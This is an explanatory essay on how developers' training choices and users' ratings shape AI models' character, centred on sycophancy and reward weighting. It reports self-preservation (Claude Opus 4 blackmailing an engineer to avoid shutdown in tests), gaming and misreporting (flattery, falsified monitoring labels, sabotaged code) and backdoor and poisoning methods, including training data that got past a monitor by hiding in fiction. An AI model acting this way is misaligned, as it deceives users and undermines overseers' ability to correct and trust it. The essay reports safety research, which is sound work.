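# When developers and users pull an AI model's values in opposite directions

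## How a model gets its character, and who has a hand in it

The AI language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each have a character, meaning the values, manner and dispositions a model shows across many conversations. Both developers and users shape it. Developer curation covers every choice a company makes about what its model learns from, such as the text it collects, the example answers it commissions and the behaviour it rewards. Public selection covers every way users' choices favour some outputs or models over others, whether or not the users mean to shape a model's character.

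A developer's written principles and its users' ratings often agree, but not always. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan for a café that needs four hundred customers a day, on a street where only two hundred people pass. Under the developer's principles, the model should be candid and point out that too few people pass the café. Instead it replies that the plan is bold and well thought out, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. The developer now has a record of a customer approving an answer that conflicts with its own principles. Researchers call such answers sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. How the rating affects the developer's models depends on how it trains them.

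### The stages of training

A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a text in almost any voice, such as a flatterer's or a stern bank manager's, but has no settled character. The developer chooses the collection, though members of the public wrote much of it.

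The later stages narrow that range. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages the company uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. If the set includes frank appraisals of bad plans, the model becomes more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them and updates the model's weights to make the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely.

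The ratings come from several reward signals, each a score for some quality of the answer. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written principles, and whether users like the answer. In the best-known version of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then scores new answers in their place.

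The weight a developer gives each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 1 on two signals, agreement with principles and users' liking. The candid reply to the café owner gets 0.9 for principles and 0.3 for liking, while the flattering reply gets 0.4 and 0.9. If principles make up 80% of the total and liking 20%, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.50. If the weights are 40% and 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.54. The order switches once liking passes about 45%, even though the principles and ratings stay the same. These figures are invented and real training combines more signals, but OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025, when a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped to make an update of its GPT-4o model sycophantic.

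Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until the next update, and text does the rest. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It is by far the quickest tool a developer has. OpenAI has rewritten ChatGPT's system prompt in a single night to correct unwanted behaviour, whereas going back to an earlier set of weights took about a day. New training is slower again: the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year. Businesses that build their own applications on a model can add instructions too. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", a narrower sense than the usual one of the company that trains the model.)

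The last influence is the conversation, which includes whatever the user has typed, any "custom instructions", and in some products a memory of earlier chats. A café owner who mentions having put their life's savings into the plan may get a gentler answer than one who doesn't, even though the model's weights are the same. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

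### Written statements of intended character

Both companies publish a document describing the character they want their models to have. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first issued in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for behaviour, usually set up to three months ahead, and separate from the methods that produce the behaviour. The company gives several reasons why its models fall short of this target. Training may lag behind a revision of the text, or may accidentally teach the wrong thing, as when a reward signal favours flattery. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly in other situations.

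On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the fact that the models have become more capable and now need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Under these values, a chain of command ranks instructions. Some rules from OpenAI come first and bind everyone, followed by instructions from application builders, then those from users, then defaults that give way to context.

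Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, plays a direct part in training, and has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance for the model. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI says it writes the Spec chiefly for humans. Much of the constitution gives reasons, because Anthropic thinks that explaining its intentions makes training more likely to instil good values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a widening difference in kind, with OpenAI writing principles and rules of action and Anthropic writing about character and virtue.

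OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same thing on flattery. In an October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to act as a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas and work, and ruled out even white lies. A user's stated opinion may change the tone of a factual answer but not its facts. In one example, a haiku has the wrong number of syllables. The acceptable reply praises what is good in the poem and also mentions the syllables, while the unacceptable one only praises. The 2026 revision keeps this position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to flatter.

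OpenAI addresses dependence less directly. It values human agency, by which it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and it has committed to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that commitment takes a good deal of judgment, since someone has to decide which time spent with a chatbot is beneficial. Under the January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should care whether the person has other people to turn to.

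In March 2026 OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as its size allows. OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The comparison slightly favours the newer models, because OpenAI judged the older ones by rules it wrote afterwards. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Users can rarely check the answers they get on these two subjects, which Anthropic described as exceptions.

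The 2026 revision of the Spec also let users shape part of the model's character. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style and left style to adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz found that the deleted guidance included instructions to love humanity and to be curious, and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If a developer lets users shape the model's style but keeps control of its values, whoever decides what counts as style also decides how much of the character users can steer.

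### The channels open to users

Users influence a model through several channels, which differ in what they change and how quickly. Two of them provide data for A/B tests, in which the developer gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with other users'. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

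| Channel | What it changes | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The weights, if the developer trains on them; the choice of version, through A/B tests | Weeks to months |
| Usage metrics, such as return visits | Mainly the choice of version | Days to weeks |
| Choice between rival models | Which versions a developer keeps, and what it aims for next | Weeks to months |
| Protest | The choice of version | Days to months |
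| Steering within a conversation | That conversation only | At once |
| Shared prompts | Each conversation in which someone uses them | At once |
| Altered weights | The weights of a copy, while the developer's own model stays the same | Hours to days |
| Published outputs | The weights of later models, if developers collect the outputs as training data | Months to years |

User ratings affect a model's weights only after the developer decides to train on them and sets how much they count. OpenAI acknowledges this role, saying that user feedback is critical to its decisions and that interpreting it correctly is its own responsibility. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* even describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a way to teach OpenAI's models how to apply the principles in the Spec. In this sense, public selection is a tool of developer curation, and the café owner's click can teach a model the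 opposite of the principle it was supposed to illustrate.

Developers have less control over altered weights and published outputs. Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain a copy without asking permission. People who post chatbot answers online rarely intend to train a model, but a later model may learn from those answers.

Ratings also bypass a safeguard that the Spec applies inside conversations. OpenAI lets context and hints change the model's tone, but requires an explicit instruction before the model departs from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, because it wants any such departure to be visible. A user who writes "just cheer me on" has therefore made a legitimate request. A thumbs-up is much vaguer because it may reflect the praise, the layout or one useful paragraph. Yet once used in training, it can shift the default for everybody, including people who would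 never have asked for praise.

### What users choose and what they would endorse

The café owner's click records a momentary preference, which is what the user liked on reading the answer. A reflective preference is what the same person would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Someone about to sign a lease may enjoy the praise but, on reflection, still want the warning. In that case, the developer's call for candour conflicts with the user's momentary preference but matches their reflective one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly distinguishes genuinely helping a customer from immediately pleasing one in its account of GPT-4o.

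OpenAI wrote the distinction into the Spec of October 2026, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that optimises for immediate approval fails people in cases they did not foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise what the user may have overlooked, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email, and then let the user decide. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. In the café example, the model would point out the number of passers-by and then, if the owner wants to go ahead, help with the plan.

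This works within a conversation because the user can reply. In training, the developer has to infer reflective preferences from the data it has. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret the flattery, but they may not. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, in which participants found sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic AI with similar questions. They also grew more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise to the other person in the dispute. A developer that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would therefore reward the same flattery as one that counted clicks.

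A developer can defend almost any unwelcome rule by claiming that users would want it if they thought harder, and the claim is difficult to test. Custom instructions are somewhat better evidence of what users want than clicks or the developer's guesses, because users write them in advance and in words. If a user's custom instructions ask for blunt criticism and the user then gives the first blunt answer a thumbs-down, the developer can probably learn more from the instructions than from the rating.

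In some conflicts, the user would want the same thing however long they thought about it. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, an adult who enjoys reading erotica with a spouse asks the model to write some. The approved reply treats the couple's interest as perfectly acceptable but declines, because OpenAI prohibited sexually explicit content at the time.

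## How developers filter data and train for character

A rule such as OpenAI's ban on explicit content has no effect until training or a system prompt makes the model follow it. A developer can build a rule or a trait into a model's weights by removing training text that conflicts with it or adding text that reinforces it. Removing text works well for keeping knowledge out of a model, but a model's character seems to depend more on what the developer adds.

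### How a pretraining filter works

A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software. The main tool is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to contain unwanted text. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless documents, known as false positives.

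When the unwanted text is rare, a filter can remove more harmless documents than unwanted ones. Suppose a developer wants to remove flattery from a million documents, of which 10,000 are flattering. A classifier that catches 90% of the flattery and wrongly flags 5% of everything else will remove 9,000 flattering documents and 49,500 others, such as wedding speeches and well-earned praise. The developer loses more than five harmless documents for each flattering one removed, and 1,000 flattering documents remain.

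In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They wanted the filtered models to know little of the biology that might help someone build a weapon. First, they had an existing language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The team trained a classifier on almost 200,000 labelled documents to review the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

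The strict version of the filter removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of pretraining. In the milder version, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in that smaller set, and the filter removed only 5.0% of it. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of what the list flagged there to be harmless.

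The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights each, and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). O'Brien and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions about risky biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a harder version that never presented the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss on other subjects.

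The effect also survived later training. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

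Ten thousand steps isn't much for a determined attacker, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on would be harder. Filtering training data also can't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models trained on filtered data answered well.

Filtering has worked less well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams, led by Maini and by Li, that removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes it. A propensity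 such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

This is still a hypothesis, but flattery is clearly a propensity. A model that had never read a flattering review could still learn from users' ratings that praise earns a high score. It might also be worse at recognising flattery in its own drafts.

### Hard filters and soft weights

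O'Brien and colleagues used a hard filter, which removes a kind of text, but developers can also use a soft weight, which only makes it rarer. For example, a developer might keep one flattering document in five or show the model other documents more often. O'Brien's team also used soft weights when it raised the share of instructive text at the end of pretraining.

Users can offset a developer's reduction in the frequency of a kind of text more easily than its complete removal. If the text makes up a share p of the data, and the developer multiplies its frequency by w, its new share is wp / (wp + 1 − p). With p at 10% and w at 0.2, flattering text falls to about 2.2% of the data. If users then make it five times as common relative to everything else, perhaps by posting flattering answers online but not candid ones, it returns to 10%. A hard filter sets w to zero, so the same fivefold increase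 leaves the share at zero. However, real filters miss some documents and new ones arrive from outside, so a hard filter remains effective only if the developer reapplies it to each new batch.

Making a text rarer in the training data may also reduce its effect less than proportionally. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, whether the model has 600 million parameters or 13 billion, and however much clean text surrounds them. Down-weighting that cut 10,000 such documents to 1,000 would probably leave the behaviour in place.

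Anthropic has studied an alternative to both, which is to confine hazardous knowledge to particular modules that the developer can switch on or off. This suits knowledge that some trusted users need. It is harder to see how it would apply to a trait like candour, which a developer wants in nearly every conversation.

### Training on principles, advice and stories

To train a model on written principles, a developer has to turn them into many examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They started from a failure in 2025, when Anthropic placed models in fictional scenarios as agents that could act by themselves with tools such as email. In one scenario, the model was given information that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him over an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a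 shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model apparently relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

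The team first trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a similar temptation and declining it, but this helped surprisingly little. Selecting the examples with the preference model, which is used in RLHF to predict what people like, worked even worse. The team believes this model was poor at identifying proper conduct in such situations. The researchers then generated new examples with added instructions for the AI to consider its values, and deleted those instructions before training. In these examples, the AI still declined the temptation, but now it usually explained why.

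| What Claude Sonnet 4 learned from | Tokens | Misbehaviour across three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| An AI declining a temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| An AI declining and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking. The advice data hardly resembled the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text modelled on them. In the tests, the AI itself faced the temptation and could act on it, while in the advice data it only talked to a user who faced it.

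Claude wrote most of the advice data. The team divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a scenario for each, then review and improve it. Claude then drafted an answer, reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit. In an invented example, the café owner might ask how to word a loan application so that the bank overlooks the lack of passers-by. The first draft might decline in a sentence, while the rewritten answer could explain why the bank needs to know and then help the owner make an honest case. Leaving out the rewriting raised misbehaviour to 19%, whereas leaving out the review of the scenario raised it only to 2%.

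Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before teaching them to chat. Some documents discussed the constitution and Claude's character. Others were stories about AIs behaving well, often in ordinary difficult conversations, and none of these was specifically about blackmail. The stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind, such as how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The team doesn't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have done the same.

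Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information. The team thinks this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats mainly how to use those facts. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with this method. They wrote documents full of false biology to replace dangerous biology, but in many cases the models' scores on dangerous biology rose. They suspect that their documents, each written separately, did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Anthropic's documents all described one character, which may be why they worked better.

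### What carried over to new situations

The model trained on the advice data improved on the three tests and also did best overall in a broader automated audit, in which another AI looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. The effect of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, though that training targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats made models behave somewhat better as agents, even though the chats didn't use the tools.

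Training on close copies of the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on close copies risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

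Anthropic states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence, although their pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. The team ran its own experiments on older models partly to rule out this exposure.

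Even with the best methods, models gave different answers when the team asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that they had learned about the character without fully adopting it. This difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards favour cheating. The same probably goes for flattery. A model that has read thousands of stories about candid AIs may still learn to flatter if users' ratings reward it strongly enough.

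### Why screening the data is not enough

Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can also make a model behave harmfully in other areas. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by other methods, including reinforcement learning. In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the original researchers said that the same kind of code caused almost no misalignment when the prompts asked for insecure code and gave a reason for wanting it. The model seems to learn from what an answer implies about whoever wrote it, as well as from the answer itself.

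A model trained to misbehave on one subject can learn to misbehave only there, but it tends to become misaligned more generally. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, produced the narrower result by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable.

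Filters can catch insecure code or bad medical advice, but they have more trouble with text that looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training data that would misalign a small experimental model but get past a monitor much like the ones that screen Anthropic's real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic has other defences and never deployed the resulting models. But a filter strict enough to remove all suspicious fiction could also remove the stories that some developers use to teach good character.

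Screening may not work against subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes took on the trait, even answering questions with "Purrfect!" A person reading the lists would find no mention of cats. Clarke and colleagues cite later work in which filtering by content did not reliably prevent this kind of transfer.

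The effect requires a teacher and a student that started from the same model, so the greatest risk to a developer comes from its own models' outputs. The effect may also depend on the training method. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, and the title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. Clarke and colleagues did see a trait pass to a student when they adjusted all the weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

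Developers can dilute suspect data with clean data, which gives the suspect data less weight without removing it. In an earlier experiment that Clarke and colleagues cite, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped subliminal learning. Their own experiments show that dilution can also backfire. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

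Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the first set, every list came with both the number task and the name Michael, and the student tended to connect German with the task. The clean lists included the task without the trait, which left the name as the better explanation. Their simple statistical model gives the fraction of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name:

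L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, which come from the source with the trait, and N is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the name. Since a name is a small part of a prompt, c is much larger than a. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 well-matched clean examples. The researchers chose these values by hand, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is weak evidence for the formula, but it reproduces the general shape of their results. It doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can teach some models the trait without any clean data.

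The pattern also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the scoring of its tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers add such prompts hoping that the trained model will learn to associate the bad behaviour with the request and avoid it elsewhere. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%, while behaviour under an ordinary prompt barely changed.

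Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, and they did not test pretraining. Even so, a developer that checks each batch of data separately could approve two batches that cause trouble together. For example, one batch might hold flattering chats from a wellness app, all with the app's own system prompt, and another might hold candid chats from elsewhere. A model trained on both might learn to be candid in general but to flatter whenever it sees that prompt. Removing such markers before mixing the batches may help, since the effect in the German experiment vanished when the researchers deleted the names.

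### How widely character training generalises

In December 2026, an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* had reported that training on a small set of advice chats improved Claude's conduct as an agent.

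Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best method also improved behaviour in longer simulated conversations and in a model 4.5 times as large, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic also searched for bad behaviour in simulations with models from six developers, including its own. Its case studies describe models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several real-world break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

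Part of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of training as one. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalisation when they trained on correct behaviour without reasons. If much alignment training still omits reasons, Lindsey's "often" is accurate and the advice data is an exception. The results on insecure code fit this reading, since a stated reason changed what the model learned there too. A refusal alone is compatible with many characters, including one that merely suspects a test, and explaining the refusal rules some of them out.

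Measurement probably accounts for some of the rest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that tests for emergent misalignment typically use anywhere from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the measured rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers picked. The choice of training examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. How well a method appears to work can therefore depend on a few dozen questions or a small part of the data.

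Few tests cover some kinds of faults. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes how Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. It did not do this for Google or OpenAI. A model could pass every blackmail test and still slant its answers in this way.

A fairer comparison would train separate copies of one current model on unexplained refusals, explained refusals, and documents about its character. Each copy would then go through full reinforcement learning, including rewards based on users' ratings, and be tested on a wide range of situations chosen by people who had not seen the training data. If the copies that learned reasons still did better in the most unfamiliar situations, poor generalisation would seem to be a fault of particular methods. If their advantage shrank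 as the situations became less familiar, Lindsey's remark would apply to the better methods too.

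## How users' approval becomes a training signal

Training on principles, advice and stories sets a model's starting point for reinforcement learning. Ratings can then make the model more candid or more flattering, depending on what people prefer and how hard the developer trains on their preferences.

### From a click to changed weights

RLHF starts with paid workers or ordinary users comparing pairs of answers. Suppose 100 people compare a candid and a flattering reply to the café owner, and 60 choose the flattering one.

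The model that learns to predict such choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a single number. Training adjusts it until the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The most common rule for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 0.41 predicts a 60% preference for the higher-scoring answer. The reward model will mostly score answers that nobody has rated, so it has to generalise from those that people did rate. If agreeable answers won many comparisons, the model may learn to give agreement itself a high score. Users who give a thumbs-up, as in the data OpenAI used for GPT-4o, rate one answer at a time, but a developer can train a network to predict these ratings in much the same way.

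The last step is the policy update, in which reinforcement learning changes the weights to favour high-scoring answers. "Policy" is the technical term for the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities for the answers it might give. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. With the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the trained model's probabilities are

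π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.)

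If only two answers are possible, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward difference / β). Suppose the café model starts with even odds and the flattering reply's reward is higher by 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 60% of the time, the same share as in the vote. With β = 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time. Training with a low β on a modest majority preference can therefore give nearly everyone the majority's answer, including people like the 40 who chose candour.

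### Mixing approval with other rewards

Developers rarely train on approval alone. In this invented example, a primary reward for accuracy and following the developer's written principles gives the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4. A reward for user approval gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If approval has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the formula gives the following results, starting from even odds between the two replies, with β = 0.1.

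| Weight of approval | Candid reply's total | Flattering reply's total | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 94% |

For example, at a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.06 higher. Dividing by β gives 0.6, and exp(0.6) is about 1.8, so the odds of flattery are 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 65%. Flattery becomes the more likely reply once the weight exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55.

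Near that point, a small change in weight has a large effect. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases flattery from 38% to 65%, or from 8% to 95% when β = 0.02. A developer that adds a little more approval to a mixture that has worked well so far may get a very different model.

The starting point also matters. If earlier training had reduced flattery to 10%, a weight of 0.6 would raise it only to about 17%. Character training can therefore soften the effect of a badly weighted reward, though the reward still pushes in the same direction.

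### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a false belief that the user states or implies. They prove that this happens exactly when agreement with the false belief correlates positively with exp(r/β) across the starting model's possible answers. When training is light, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

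When training is heavy, a developer that checks only average rewards can wrongly expect less sycophancy, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction of the café owner's mistake scores 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 1. Corrections have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to correct or agree, training with β = 1 leaves it agreeing about 49% of the time. Heavier training, with β = 0.1, makes it agree 99.7% of the time, almost always with the charming reply.

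How much training changes the model also depends on how unsure the model was at the start. If it almost always corrects a certain mistake, whatever the user believes, training has few answers that agree with the mistaken user to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias for or against agreement to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The bias depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning each comparison, so near-unanimous votes count heavily. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% in the tenth, it has won 54% of all votes, yet the reward will on average favour correction. A majority preference for agreement is therefore not enough to make a model more sycophantic.

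Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour answers that share it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up data are a particularly risky source, because users like the café owner are rating replies to their own plans.

To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, the team added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts.

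The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others. Across the whole set, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The mathematics assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, but sycophancy changed in the predicted direction even under the experiments' less ideal conditions.

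In the same analysis, the smallest correction that stops training from adding sycophancy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example with approval at 0.6, subtracting 0.06 from the flattering reply's reward would return that reply to its original 50%. The developer would need software that reliably recognises such agreement, which is hard because people often imply their beliefs without stating them.

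### Whether people prefer to hear agreement

Whether the reward favours flattery depends first on what people like. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports the largest experiments. The team first measured how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who trusted sycophantic answers more and became more certain that they were right.

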